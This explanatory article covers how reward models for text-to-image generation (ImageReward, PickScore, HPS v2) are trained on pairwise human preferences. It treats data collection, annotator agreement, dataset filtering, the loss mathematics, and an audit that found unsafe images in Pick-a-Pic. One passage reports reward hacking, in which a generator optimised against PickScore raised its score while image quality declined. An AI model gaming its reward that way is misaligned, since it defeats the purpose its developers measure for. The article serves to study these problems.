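# Learning reward models from pairwise human preferences for text-to-image generation

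## What a preference-trained image score is and why it was needed

A preference-trained image score is a number that a model computes from a text prompt and an image to predict how much people will like the image as a response to the prompt. To build such a model, researchers show people two images made from the same prompt, record which one each person prefers, and fine-tune a model until the preferred image usually gets the higher score. They call the result a reward model, after the term in reinforcement learning for the quantity that training tries to raise. Since 2023, researchers have used these scores to select good images and to compare and train image generators.

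*Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) includes an example in its annotator guidelines with the prompt "A cat with two horns on its head". One image shows a cat with elf ears instead of horns. The other is blurred, with severe structural faults and repeated parts. The guidelines rank the elf-eared cat first. When a person makes the same choice, the prompt, the two images and the choice form a preference pair (some datasets also allow a tie). The reward model receives the prompt and images without the choice, and has to give the elf-eared cat the higher score.

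The same guidelines include a second prompt, for a ginger-haired mouse mechanic in blue overalls. The two images for this prompt look about equally good, so annotators should prefer the one that fits the prompt. A useful score has to reproduce both judgements, so it has to weigh how good an image looks against its prompt faithfulness, meaning how fully it shows what the prompt describes. Nobody has a formula for that trade-off, so researchers collect people's choices between images.

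### How a generator makes an image

Most generators in this field are diffusion models. During training, a program gradually adds random noise to a real image until almost nothing but noise remains. A neural network learns to estimate the noise in these noisy images, using the caption as well. Generation reverses the process, starting from pure random noise and removing some of the estimated noise at each step until an image is left (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2026, *Towards General Preference Alignment*). Wu and colleagues ran 50 such steps for Stable Diffusion, a widely used open generator.

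The starting noise is different on every run, so one prompt can yield any number of images. Wu and colleagues found that this noise strongly influences the layout of the picture. Without it, a single generator would produce the same image every time for a given prompt, so there would be no second image to compare and no point in generating many and keeping the best.

Users can also set a guidance scale, which controls how strongly the prompt steers the image. The usual method comes from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. They randomly withheld the condition during training (a class label in their experiments, the prompt in a text-to-image model), so that one network could estimate the noise both with it and without it. At each step the program computes both estimates and combines them:

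guided estimate = estimate without prompt + s × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

Here s is the guidance scale. At 0 the prompt has no effect, at 1 the result is the ordinary estimate with the prompt, and above 1 the program goes past that estimate, further in the direction of the prompt. More guidance makes individual images better but less varied. People tend to like the result. In *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023), when people chose between images from the same generator, those made at a scale of 9 usually beat those made at a scale of 3.

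### CLIP and cosine similarity

Two of the three founding reward models began as CLIP, a joint image-text model from OpenAI. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million images from the internet and their accompanying text. CLIP has two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, which each turn their input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Both embeddings have the same length (1,024 numbers in the version Wu and colleagues used), so a picture and a sentence become points in the same space and a program can measure how close they are.

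The measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It equals the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. CLIP rescales every embedding to length one first, so the division is unnecessary. For example, the two-number embeddings (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) have a similarity of 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96.

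Radford and colleagues trained CLIP to match images with their texts. In each batch of 32,768 image-text pairs, they adjusted both encoders to raise the similarity of each true pair and lower that of every false pairing. Cosine similarities span only a narrow range, so CLIP multiplies them by a learned temperature factor before converting them into probabilities. They capped this factor at 100 to keep training stable.

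### From scores to choices: the Bradley-Terry model

A similarity is a number and a preference is a choice, and something has to connect them. Reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have applied to paired comparisons since the 1950s and which also underlies the Elo ratings of chess players. It assumes that the probability of preferring one item over another depends only on the difference between their scores. If image A has score a and image B has score b, then

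probability that a person prefers A = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a))

Two images with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the chance for the higher-scoring image to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. For the prompt "A fantasy illustration of a cat standing on a rooftop", Wu and colleagues report scores of 29.93 for an image from the generator Deliberate and 29.39 for one from ChilloutMix. These scores are cosine similarities multiplied by 100. The lead of 0.54 points gives a predicted 63% chance that a person prefers the Deliberate image. Without the factor of 100, the lead would be 0.0054 and the predicted chance 50.1%.

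The assumption puts all images for a prompt on a single line from worst to best, so if people prefer A to B and B to C, the model must predict that they prefer A to C. Hu and colleagues object that human preferences can be circular, as in rock-paper-scissors. This can happen even if each person is consistent. Suppose three people rank three images from best to worst, one as A, B, C, another as B, C, A and the third as C, A, B. Then two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores reproduces those majorities. A reward model trained on many people's choices will learn some compromise between them, and its scores don't show that people disagreed.

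### Why the earlier measures fell short

Before 2023, the standard way to judge an image generator was the Fréchet inception distance (FID). It passes a large set of generated images and a set of real photographs through an image-recognition network, then compares the averages and spread of the resulting features. A lower distance is better. The calculation does not use the prompts. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *ImageReward* that FID also describes only whole sets of images, so it cannot help anyone choose between two images.

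FID also ranked generators badly. Kirstain and colleagues ran three generators at three guidance scales each, had people rank the nine resulting images for each of 100 photo captions, and compared those rankings with FID's. The correlation was −0.900, meaning people generally preferred the systems with worse FID. Ignoring the prompt would explain a correlation near zero, but not a strongly negative one. Kirstain and colleagues suspect the guidance scale is the cause, since high settings produce vivid images that people like but that look less like the everyday photographs in the reference set.

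A comparison by Xu and colleagues fits that explanation. They ranked six generators by FID and by human judgement, and tuned the guidance scale before computing FID, which should remove much of the effect. The rank correlation between the two was 0.09. DALL·E 2 had the best FID but came third with people, while Openjourney came first with people and fifth on FID. The size of the failure is uncertain, because there were only six generators and people judged images for user-written prompts, while the FID figures came from photo captions. But neither test gives any reason to trust FID as a guide to what people like.

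An alternative was CLIP score (also written CLIPScore), the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the prompt and the image. It takes the prompt into account and works on single images. However, CLIP was trained to identify which caption belongs to which image, and a malformed cat still matches "a cat" much better than nearly any other caption in the batch. According to *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026), CLIP score can miss failures in realism, visual quality and fine-grained composition. In the six-generator comparison by Xu and colleagues, CLIP score did better than FID, with a rank correlation of 0.60, but it ranked Stable Diffusion 1.4 first, while people ranked it fourth.

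The LAION aesthetic predictor has the opposite gap. It estimates how highly people would rate a picture's looks, but it doesn't take the prompt as input, so a good-looking picture of a dog gets the same score whether the user asked for a dog or a lighthouse. LAION, the group behind the image collection used to train Stable Diffusion, built the predictor as a small network on top of CLIP's image features and trained it on absolute ratings of single photographs and generated images.

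Adding the two numbers together would require somebody to decide how much beauty makes up for a missing horn. Learning from human judgements avoids that decision. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023) took the first step in *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, using labels on single images. They generated about 27,500 images from simple prompts about number, colour and background, such as "Two blue dogs in the forest", and had people mark each image "good" or "bad" according to whether it matched the prompt. They then trained a small network to predict the label from the CLIP embeddings of the image and prompt. Its predictions agreed with people's judgements more often than CLIP score did.

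Labeling images "good" or "bad" works when the prompt gives a clear test, such as whether the image contains two blue dogs. Lee and colleagues themselves expected rankings to work better for artistic or open-ended prompts. Two acceptable oil paintings of sunflowers would both be labeled "good", even if one is better. People also differ in how strict they are, so two judges may label the same painting differently even when they agree on which of two paintings they prefer.

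### The founding models and their uses

Three reward models that learn from comparisons appeared within months of this work, and most later research builds on them or uses them as baselines.

| Reward model | Year | Backbone | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 2023 | BLIP | About 137,000 comparisons by trained annotators |
| PickScore | 2023 | CLIP (ViT-H/14) | Pick-a-Pic: about 584,000 choices by users of a web app |
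| HPS v2 | 2023 | CLIP (ViT-H/14) | HPD v2: about 798,000 choices by hired annotators, including the test set |

PickScore and HPS v2, like CLIP, score an image by the similarity between its embedding and the prompt's. Fine-tuning moves the embeddings so that preferred images end up closer to their prompts. ImageReward is built on BLIP, another joint image-text model, and mixes the image and text features inside the network before a final layer turns them into a number. Newer reward models often replace CLIP or BLIP with a large vision-language model, which is a language model that also takes images as input. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained one of these on about 5 million votes. It still produces a Bradley-Terry score, and they used the three-year-old PickScore alongside it.

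Kirstain and colleagues named four uses for such a score. The simplest is ranking, where a user generates, say, a hundred images for a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. The score can also be used to remove poor images from a collection before a generator trains on it. Researchers can compare generators by averaging the scores of the images each one makes from a fixed list of prompts. They can also use the score as a training target, changing the generator's weights so that its images score higher.

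These uses depend on the score in different ways. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) notes that reward models learn from pairs but then grade images one at a time. Both images in a pair share a prompt, so adding ten points to every image for one prompt would leave all the predicted choices unchanged. The comparisons therefore cannot show whether 28 for a castle is better than 27 for a teapot. Ranking images for a single prompt and comparing two generators on the same prompts are both safe, because any such offset cancels out. Filtering a mixed collection with one cut-off is less safe, since some prompts may simply score higher than others.

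Training a generator against the preference score risks reward hacking, in which the generator raises the score by exploiting its errors, while people find the images no better, or even worse. Ban and colleagues saw this when they optimised the generator FLUX.2-dev against PickScore alone. The score kept rising, but image quality soon levelled off and then declined.

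## Collecting human comparisons of images

A reward model learns only the preferences recorded in its training pairs, so what it learns depends on who made the choices, which images they saw and which instructions they followed. Researchers have gathered these pairs mainly by logging the choices of people who were making images for themselves and by hiring annotators.

### Who makes the choices

The first large dataset came from chat logs. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score*, downloaded the history of a Discord channel where a bot ran Stable Diffusion. A user sent a prompt and the bot returned several images, usually four. If the user sent one back for refinement, the researchers recorded it as preferred and the rest as rejected. Their dataset, HPD v1, contains 25,205 choices by 2,659 people, who chose for their own purposes and without instructions. The image a user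 refined may not be the one they thought best, because they might pick a flawed image whose composition was worth saving.

Kirstain and colleagues built a web app, Pick-a-Pic, and advertised it on social media to reach people with a real interest in making images. Users logged in with a Gmail or Discord account and agreed to have their prompts and choices published. PickScore's training set has 583,747 examples from 4,375 users, an average of 133 each.

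For ImageReward, Xu and colleagues recruited annotators through a data annotation company and turned away candidates who agreed too rarely with the researchers and with other annotators. For HPD v2, Wu and colleagues hired 50 labelers at 20 yuan an hour and 7 quality checkers at 25 yuan an hour. Candidates ranked 300 groups of images as a test, and 61% were hired. Candidates whose rankings had low agreement with the checkers' could still be hired if they could explain their choices. The HPD v2 paper lists these annotators as "Expert" in a table of datasets, but elsewhere describes them as average people without training in art appreciation.

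Public leaderboards now supply far more choices than any of these projects. On Arena (also written LMArena), users compare two images without knowing which generators made them. Ban and colleagues, who work at the company that runs the site, assembled about 5 million votes from 16 April 2025 to 7 June 2026. They released only about 1,000 items, so outsiders cannot audit the whole collection. According to *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), Alibaba's AI Arena instead uses more than 200 evaluators from various professions and reports a generator's results only after at least 10,000 comparisons.

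| Dataset | Who judges | Prompts | Source of images | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPD v1 | Discord users | Their own | Stable Diffusion | Pick one of two to four |
| Pick-a-Pic | Web app users | Their own | Stable Diffusion variants | Pick one of two, or a tie |
| ImageReward | Trained annotators | DiffusionDB | Stable Diffusion | Rate, then rank four to nine, with some ties |
| HPD v2 (training) | Contractors | Cleaned DiffusionDB and photo captions | Four generators and real photographs | Rank four |
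| Arena votes | Leaderboard users | Users' own | More than 100 generators | Compare two |

Kirstain and colleagues argue that the person who wrote the prompt is the best judge, because a prompt often describes only part of what its writer wants. A hired annotator sees only the words. The researchers' friends and colleagues, acting as expert judges, scored 68.0% when predicting the choices of Pick-a-Pic users, against 56.8% for random guessing (the measure gives half a point when only one side declares a tie). In HPD v1, where most prompts had four images, other people picked the user's favourite 42.0% of the time, against 26.1% by chance. Outsiders evidently miss much of what decided the choice. Some of that could be the user's private intention and some could be inconsistency, and neither test separates the two.

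### Which prompts people judge

When people make images for themselves, a small share of prompts accounts for much of the data. Wu and colleagues found that prompts occurring more than 50 times in Pick-a-Pic make up only 4.7% of the distinct prompts but 34.9% of the examples. The app encourages repetition because it keeps offering new images for a prompt until the user changes it. A model trained on the raw examples would learn a great deal about a few subjects, so Kirstain and colleagues weighted each example in inverse proportion to the frequency of its prompt. Every prompt then has roughly equal influence, and the heavily repeated ones account for about 4.7% of the training signal.

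ImageReward and HPD v2 both take prompts from DiffusionDB, a public collection of 1.8 million prompts and the images that Stable Diffusion users made from them on Discord. The prompts are skewed toward certain terms. About 15.0% name one artist, Greg Rutkowski, and 28.5% include "artstation", the name of a digital art website. A generator whose training data did not include the word "artstation" may not respond to it, so prompts that use it put that generator at an unfair disadvantage. Many prompts also combine conflicting styles, such as Renaissance oil painting and hyperrealism, and annotators cannot judge how faithful an image is to a prompt that contradicts itself.

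Wu and colleagues told ChatGPT to rewrite each prompt in one sentence, leaving out anything unrelated to the main content, including resolution, lighting, image quality, artists and platforms. This made artist names, platform names and contradictions rarer, but it also removed things that users had asked for. One user requested the goddess Isis as a Renaissance oil painting, and ChatGPT reduced this to "a regal depiction of the Egyptian goddess Isis". Another requested a portrait of Robert Redford as the *Star Wars* character Jacen Solo, and ChatGPT left out Redford.

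Xu and colleagues kept the original wording of prompts and trained a classifier to identify phrases meant only to improve image quality, such as "8k" and "highly detailed". Annotators generally gave higher ratings to images from prompts with a larger share of these phrases, including for how well the image matched the text. This is a correlation across different prompts, so it doesn't prove that the phrases caused the higher ratings. Still, it suggests that cleaning prompts makes them easier to judge but less like the ones people give to generators.

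To choose 10,000 prompts from the 1.8 million, Xu and colleagues embedded each prompt and linked it to its 150 nearest neighbours. To spread the selection across topics, a program then picked prompts one at a time, using a score that depends on how many of a prompt's neighbours remain unselected. Even so, prompts about people or art make up 65% of the 8,878 that remained after annotation.

HPD v2 also takes 28,172 of its 107,515 training prompts from the captions in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The captions are clearly written and come with a real photograph to compare against, but they describe scenes such as skis leaning on a gate, while many users want pictures of things that can't be photographed.

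### Which generators make the images

All the images in HPD v1 and ImageReward's dataset came from Stable Diffusion. Pick-a-Pic used Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 (a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion) and versions of Stable Diffusion XL, at various guidance scales. A reward model trained on any of these datasets learns from the images of one model family, and may misjudge images with different strengths and faults. To broaden the range, HPD v2 took its training images from CogView2, DALL·E 2, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0, and COCO photographs. Its test set adds images from five more generators, so reward models can be tested on kinds of images that were not in the training set.

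That range soon became dated. *HPSv3* (2025) points out that HPD v2's coverage stops at Stable Diffusion 2.0 and that its real photographs are of low quality, so it has no examples of very good images. The successor dataset, HPDv3, adds high-quality photographs and newer generators such as FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3. A vision-language model describes each photograph, and generators then make images from the description, so the real and generated images share a prompt. A leaderboard stays current for longer because new generators keep joining it, and the Arena votes cover more than 100 generators.

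### Turning rankings into pairs

In Pick-a-Pic, the user chooses between two images, the app replaces the rejected one, and the user chooses again. Each choice yields one pair. A ranking of *n* images yields n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Each training group in HPD v2 has four images and so yields six pairs, which makes 645,090 pairs from 107,515 groups.

The test set has 400 groups. Of these, 300 contain nine images each, or 36 pairs, and 100 contain ten images each, or 45 pairs. That makes 15,300 pairs, and ten people judged every group, for a total of 153,000 comparisons. Training and test sets together give the 798,090 choices that Wu and colleagues advertise. (Their abstract describes these as choices on 433,760 pairs of images, but 433,760 is the number of images.)

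Ranking saves labour, but pairs from the same ranking are not independent evidence. The 645,090 training pairs come from only 107,515 rankings, each made by one person. If that person misread the prompt, as many as six pairs are wrong. A ranking also can't capture circular preferences, which separate choices like those in Pick-a-Pic can record. Pick-a-Pic's choices aren't independent either, though, because the winning image stays on screen for the next comparison.

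*K-Sort Eval* (2026) uses votes from K-Sort Arena, where people also rank several generators' images at once. Each vote again yields six pairs, so just over 1,800 votes on text-to-image generators produced more than 10,800 pairs.

The datasets also handle ties differently. Kirstain and colleagues piloted three designs: four images without ties, two images without ties, and two images with ties. The third design kept users most engaged and gave the highest agreement between judges. Ties make up about 12% of the examples (71,907 of 583,747), according to *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025). HPD v2 records a winner for every pair, so its annotators had to order images they may have liked equally.

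ImageReward's annotators dragged images into five slots from best to worst, with at most two images per slot. With nine images, four slots must hold two each, so an annotator must declare four ties and can order only 32 of the 36 pairs. With five images or fewer, ties are optional. The 10,000 selected prompts had 177,304 possible image pairs, and 136,892 remained after annotation. Discarded prompts and ties would both reduce the number.

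### What the instructions ask for

Wu and colleagues told HPD v2's annotators to consider both "universal and personal aesthetic appeal". Under their first rule, which the horned-cat example follows, annotators should prefer a more attractive and better-made image to one that fits the prompt better. They should decide by fit to the prompt only when the images are nearly equal in appeal and quality.

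Xu and colleagues gave ImageReward's annotators three criteria:

- Alignment means that the image shows the objects, attributes and relationships in the prompt.
- Fidelity means that things have their proper form. Spider-Man should have two legs and a unicorn one horn.
- Harmlessness excludes pornographic, violent or demeaning images and those that cause psychological discomfort.

ImageReward's instructions list alignment with the prompt first, but for most tasks they rank fidelity and harmlessness above it. The two datasets are therefore more similar than a list of criteria suggests, since in both a better-made image can beat one that matches the prompt more closely. They differ most when one image matches the prompt clearly better and has only slight faults. ImageReward's instructions make an exception and rank that image first, but under HPD v2's first rule, the more attractive and better-made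 image should still win.

The annotation procedure may matter as much as the rules annotators follow. ImageReward's annotators first rated each image from 1 to 7 for alignment, fidelity and overall quality, and marked problems such as malformed bodies, which they found in about 21% of images. They then ranked the group, and the software rejected any ranking that contradicted the ratings, so annotators could not ignore their alignment ratings in favor of a more attractive picture.

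Annotators could also misunderstand a prompt and judge the images against a different request. The prompts were mostly in English, and many referred to Western artists and characters. Both sets of instructions explain what to do when machine translation garbles a name or an unfamiliar term, which is usually to search for pictures of it online.

Pick-a-Pic asked users only which image they preferred, and they often made the same trade-off as HPD v2's first rule. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* reports that many winning images have better detail than the losing ones but fit the prompt less well. The paper measured both qualities with automatic scores, including CLIP score, so its evidence is indirect. Ban and colleagues argue more generally that a missing object or a broken constraint rarely decides a comparison, so a model trained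 on votes learns little about either.

One remedy is to ask annotators several questions instead of one. *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) argues that HPS v2 and its predecessor mainly capture overall preference and ignore the variety of people's tastes. It introduces MHP, a dataset of preferences on separate aspects of images from nine generators. Whoever uses the data still has to make the trade-off, but can decide how to make it.

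### How often people agree

Wu and colleagues measured agreement on HPD v2's test set, where ten people ranked every group of images. For each pair of generators, they calculated how often two annotators put the images in the same order, which would happen half the time if both chose at random. The rate was lowest for FuseDream and VQGAN+CLIP, at 61.6%, and highest for Stable Diffusion 2.0 and GLIDE, at 93.1%.

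A little algebra shows what these rates mean. If a share *p* of people prefer image A, two randomly chosen people agree when both prefer A or both prefer B:

probability of agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If every prompt has the same split, an agreement rate of 93.1% corresponds to a split of about 96 to 4, and 61.6% to about 74 to 26. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these splits correspond to score differences of about 3.3 and 1. With a 74–26 split, about one label in four goes against the majority even if everybody judges carefully. Nearly any way of judging leads to the same choice when one image is much better, but when two images are close, the choice depends on which flaw a person notices first, such as an odd hand or a missing object, and on how much each flaw matters to that person.

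HPD v2's training set consists almost entirely of pairs on which people often disagree. The high agreement rates in the test set come from comparisons with weak generators such as GLIDE and LAFITE, which the training set doesn't include. Among the four generators and the photographs in the training set, agreement ranges from 62.1% to 71.0% and averages 66%. That average corresponds to a split of about 79 to 21 between the two images, so roughly one training label in five would go against the majority. Only one person ranked each training group, so the dataset has no other rankings with which to correct those labels.

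ImageReward reports similar agreement rates. Two annotators agreed on 65.3% of pairs on average, and the researchers agreed with one another on 71.2%. All of the images came from Stable Diffusion, so there were probably pairs of similar quality there too. The similar rates also suggest that ImageReward's longer instructions and prior ratings did not make people much more consistent, although differences in prompts and images make this comparison less reliable.

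This kind of disagreement between annotators may come from carelessness or from different tastes, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they usually cannot tell which. Extra votes on a pair help in both cases because they reveal the split, which a single label would hide.

### Filtering out careless votes

Carelessness is easier to detect in a person's whole record than in one vote. Kirstain and colleagues banned users who judged unreasonably fast or ran several copies of the app at once. To keep a few enthusiasts from dominating the data, they also capped each user at 1,000 interactions and raised the limit periodically. Ban and colleagues removed careless voters and low-quality prompts from the Arena votes before training.

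*Reference-Free Image Quality Assessment for Virtual Try-On via Human Feedback* (2026) shows how much such filtering can remove. The researchers collected 1,149,144 judgements of images that show a person wearing a chosen garment. Annotators rated images on a three-level scale rather than choosing between pairs, but unreliable annotators are a problem for both methods. Each annotator had 50 tasks, including five with obvious answers. The researchers excluded anyone who failed the obvious tasks, gave the same answer more than 80% of the time, or disagreed with the majority in more than 60% of cases. This left 480,412 judgements, and discarding questionnaires with low agreement reduced the total to 431,800.

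Average agreement rose from 0.286 to 0.550 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Part of that rise was inevitable, because the researchers had removed people and questionnaires for disagreeing. Failing an obvious task is good evidence of carelessness, but differing from the majority may only reflect unusual taste. A dataset that excludes people with unusual taste will make preferences look more uniform than they are.

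*K-Sort Eval* keeps a group of images only if the voter's ranking is sufficiently consistent with the generators' overall leaderboard positions. This filter may suit a test of whether an automatic judge can rank generators, but it would harm reward model training. It removes many cases where a weaker generator made the better image, and a reward model has to get those right because it scores individual images.

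Some researchers filter with existing scores instead. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* tried keeping only Pick-a-Pic pairs in which the winner also scored higher on automatic measures of beauty and prompt faithfulness. The strictest filter produced a reward model that focused on beauty and neglected the prompt. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* used PickScore to select 5,000 clearer pairs from each dataset, but used human or separately generated labels for which image was preferred. This selection is still less likely to keep pairs to which PickScore gives similar scores, even if people would find the choice easy. The same paper describes HPD v2 as cleaner than Pick-a-Pic but still biased.

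### Unsafe images in Pick-a-Pic

Kirstain and colleagues used a list of forbidden phrases to block and filter prompts, but acknowledged that some unsafe images remained. *Is What You Ask For What You Get?* (2024) audited ten random samples of 1,000 examples from the training set, keeping the preferred image from each example, or a random one if there was a tie. The auditors used an object detector to list what the images showed, counted which concepts appeared together, and traced suspicious combinations back to their prompts. They found child sexual abuse material, pornography, and sexualised images of women, girls and children.

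The phrase list had missed these images because the prompts were often innocuous. For instance, "Japanese redhead woman" produced a nude. A filter that checks only prompts cannot detect unsafe content added by the generator. HPD v2's main safeguards, a toxicity threshold and DALL·E 2's safety checker, also checked prompts. For HPD v1, Wu and colleagues used the Discord bot's detector to remove unsafe images.

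The audit shows that the dataset contained the material and that some of it was labelled "preferred", but not how strongly users favoured such images, because the researchers examined the winning images without comparing them with the losing ones. Some winners may only have been the less objectionable of two, since the app gave users no way to reject both images and keep the same prompt. If both images in a pair are sexual, the choice gives a reward model little information about whether to prefer sexual content. The harmful training signal comes from pairs in which a sexualised image beat an ordinary one, and the auditors did not count those. After the auditors reported the flagged examples, Kirstain and colleagues took the dataset offline.

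### Separating training and test prompts

In Pick-a-Pic, the winning image stays on screen, so one image can appear in several pairs. If researchers split the examples at random, some of those pairs would land in the training set and others in the test set. A reward model could then do well on the test by remembering which image had won.

Kirstain and colleagues divided the data by prompt. They sampled 1,000 prompts, each from a different user, and kept one example per prompt so that no prolific user or popular prompt could dominate the result. They put half of these examples in a validation set, for choosing between versions of the model, and half in the test set. The training set contains only examples with other prompts, but it can include other choices by the same users, so the test measures how well a model handles new prompts, not necessarily new users.

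Xu and colleagues also split ImageReward's data by prompt, but took their 466 test prompts from annotators who agreed more often with the researchers. This probably makes the test labels more consistent, but it also means that a model scores higher when its rankings match the researchers' taste.

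## Fine-tuning the image and text encoders on the comparisons

CLIP turns a prompt and an image into embeddings and measures how close they are. To make a reward model from it, researchers keep this calculation and adjust the encoders' weights until the preferred image in a pair is usually closer to the prompt than the rejected one. Each training step changes the weights to reduce a loss, which measures how badly the model predicted a person's choice.

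### The score and the loss

For a prompt x and an image y, Kirstain and colleagues define PickScore as

s(x, y) = T · E_txt(x) · E_img(y)

E_txt(x) is the prompt embedding and E_img(y) is the image embedding. Both have length one, so their dot product is the cosine similarity. T is CLIP's learned temperature factor. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives its final value in CLIP as 100, written as division by 1/100. The HPS v2 training code on Hugging Face caps T at 100 during fine-tuning.

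A pair gives two scores, s₁ and s₂. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum:

p̂₁ = exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(s₁) gives 1 / (1 + exp(s₂ − s₁)), which is the Bradley-Terry formula. The predicted probability for the second image is p̂₂ = 1 − p̂₁.

The person's choice becomes a pair of target probabilities, [p₁, p₂]. It is [1, 0] if they preferred the first image, [0, 1] if they preferred the second and [0.5, 0.5] for a tie. The loss is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

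L = p₁(log p₁ − log p̂₁) + p₂(log p₂ − log p̂₂)

The logarithms are natural, and a term whose p is zero counts as zero. When there is a winner, its p is 1 and log 1 is 0, so almost everything drops out:

L = −log p̂(winner) = log(1 + exp(s(loser) − s(winner)))

This is the Bradley-Terry log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. Minimising its sum over all pairs makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. Wu and colleagues use the same loss for HPS v2, where every pair has a winner. Xu and colleagues leave out ties and write ImageReward's loss as a function of the score difference, which is equivalent. *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) trains the forerunner of HPS v2 on choices from up to four images, raising the prompt's similarity to the chosen image and lowering its similarity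 to all the others.

### What one comparison changes

The gradient shows how strongly a pair pushes on each score. The logarithm of each predicted probability is log p̂ᵢ = sᵢ − log(exp(s₁) + exp(s₂)). Substituting this into the loss, and using the fact that p₁ and p₂ add up to 1, gives

L = log(exp(s₁) + exp(s₂)) − p₁s₁ − p₂s₂ + a constant

The constant depends only on the person's choice. The derivative of the first term with respect to s₁ is exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂)), which is p̂₁ again, so

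∂L/∂s₁ = p̂₁ − p₁

The gradient of the loss with respect to the first image's score is the predicted preference for that image minus the actual preference. The gradient for the second image's score has the same size and the opposite sign. Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the score of the image that was preferred more than predicted and lowers the other score.

Suppose the prompt has a similarity of 0.22 with the first image and 0.20 with the second. With T = 100 the scores are 22 and 20, and the predicted probability that a person prefers the first image is 1 / (1 + exp(−2)) = 0.88.

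| The person's choice | Target | Loss | Gradient for the first score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First image | [1, 0] | 0.13 | −0.12 |
| Second image | [0, 1] | 2.13 | +0.88 |
| Tie | [0.5, 0.5] | 0.43 | +0.38 |

If the person agrees with the model that the first image is better, the gradient on the scores is small. If they choose the second image, the gradient is about seven times as large and has the opposite sign. A tie pulls the two scores together until they are equal, when the loss for that comparison is zero.

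Because of the factor of 100, small changes in the embeddings can represent a preference. For example, if people split 79 to 21 between two images, the corresponding score difference is 1.3, or 0.013 in cosine similarity.

If a share q of people prefer the first image, the average gradient over many votes is p̂₁ − q, so the loss is lowest when the prediction p̂₁ equals q. But most pairs have only one label, and the loss on a single label keeps falling however large the winner's lead becomes. A model that can memorise individual pairs will therefore become too confident about them. It has to learn the split from similar pairs instead.

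The same algebra shows why a preference score cannot distinguish two images that nobody can choose between from two images that divide people sharply. If each image gets one vote, the gradients are p̂₁ − 1 and p̂₁, which average to p̂₁ − 0.5, the same gradient as a tie.

The push on the scores passes through to the embeddings. Leaving aside the rescaling to length one, the gradient for the prompt's embedding is

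T · (p̂₁ − p₁) · (E_img(y₁) − E_img(y₂))

A training step therefore moves the prompt's embedding towards that of the winning image and away from that of the losing one. It also moves the winning image's embedding towards the prompt's and the losing image's away from it. The step makes these moves by changing the encoders' weights. Because the same weights determine the embeddings of all other prompts and images, each step shifts those too, which is how a model trained on one set of pairs can predict choices about new ones.

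### Scores for different prompts

These formulas imply that scores for different prompts need not be comparable, because adding the same constant to all of one prompt's scores does not change the loss.

In a two-encoder model, such offsets between prompts come from the average image embedding. Each image's embedding is the sum of this average and a remainder particular to that image. The product of the prompt's embedding with the average is the same for every image, so it cancels when the loss compares two images, but it can differ between prompts. The average is substantial, since Liang and colleagues found a mean cosine similarity of 0.47 between CLIP's embeddings of different photographs.

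CLIP's original training limited these offsets. The model also had to match each image to its own text among all the texts in the batch, so a text that scored high with every image would have caused errors. Preference training drops that comparison, so nothing in the loss stops the offsets from drifting, though they may not drift far in a short run with small steps.

Wu and colleagues used HPS v2 to score 20 generators on four lists of prompts, and 18 of the 20 had a higher average on the animation prompts than on the concept-art prompts. Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, for example, averaged 28.24 on animation and 27.60 on concept art. If two images for the same prompt differed by 0.64, HPS v2 would predict that 65% of people prefer the higher-scoring one. The same difference between the averages for two lists could mean that the generator is better at animation, or only that animation prompts get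 higher scores.

Researchers can avoid the problem by using only the order of the scores for each prompt. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* reports average scores for PickScore, but for ImageReward it gives the percentage of prompts on which each method scores highest. This prevents a few prompts with very large score differences from dominating the result, but it counts a narrow win the same as a wide one.

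### The part of the score that ignores the prompt

The other property concerns the part that all prompts have in common. Write the embedding of a prompt as m + d(x), where m is the average over all prompts and d(x) is what distinguishes this prompt from the average. The score then splits in two:

s(x, y) = T · m · E_img(y) + T · d(x) · E_img(y)

The first term is a general quality score. It depends on the image but not the prompt, so it adds the same amount to an image's score whatever the user asked for.

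An exaggerated example with two-number embeddings shows the effect. Let "a castle" have the embedding (0.8, 0.6) and "a teapot" (0.8, −0.6). Their average is (0.8, 0), so the first number is the common part and the second distinguishes castles from teapots. Suppose that, after training, the first number of an image's embedding measures polish. A polished image that only vaguely resembles a castle, (0.96, 0.28), has a similarity of 0.94 with "a castle". A plain but unmistakable castle, (0.28, 0.96), has a similarity of only 0.80, so it ranks lower. The first number contributes 0.77 of the polished image's similarity, and would contribute the same amount if the prompt were "a teapot".

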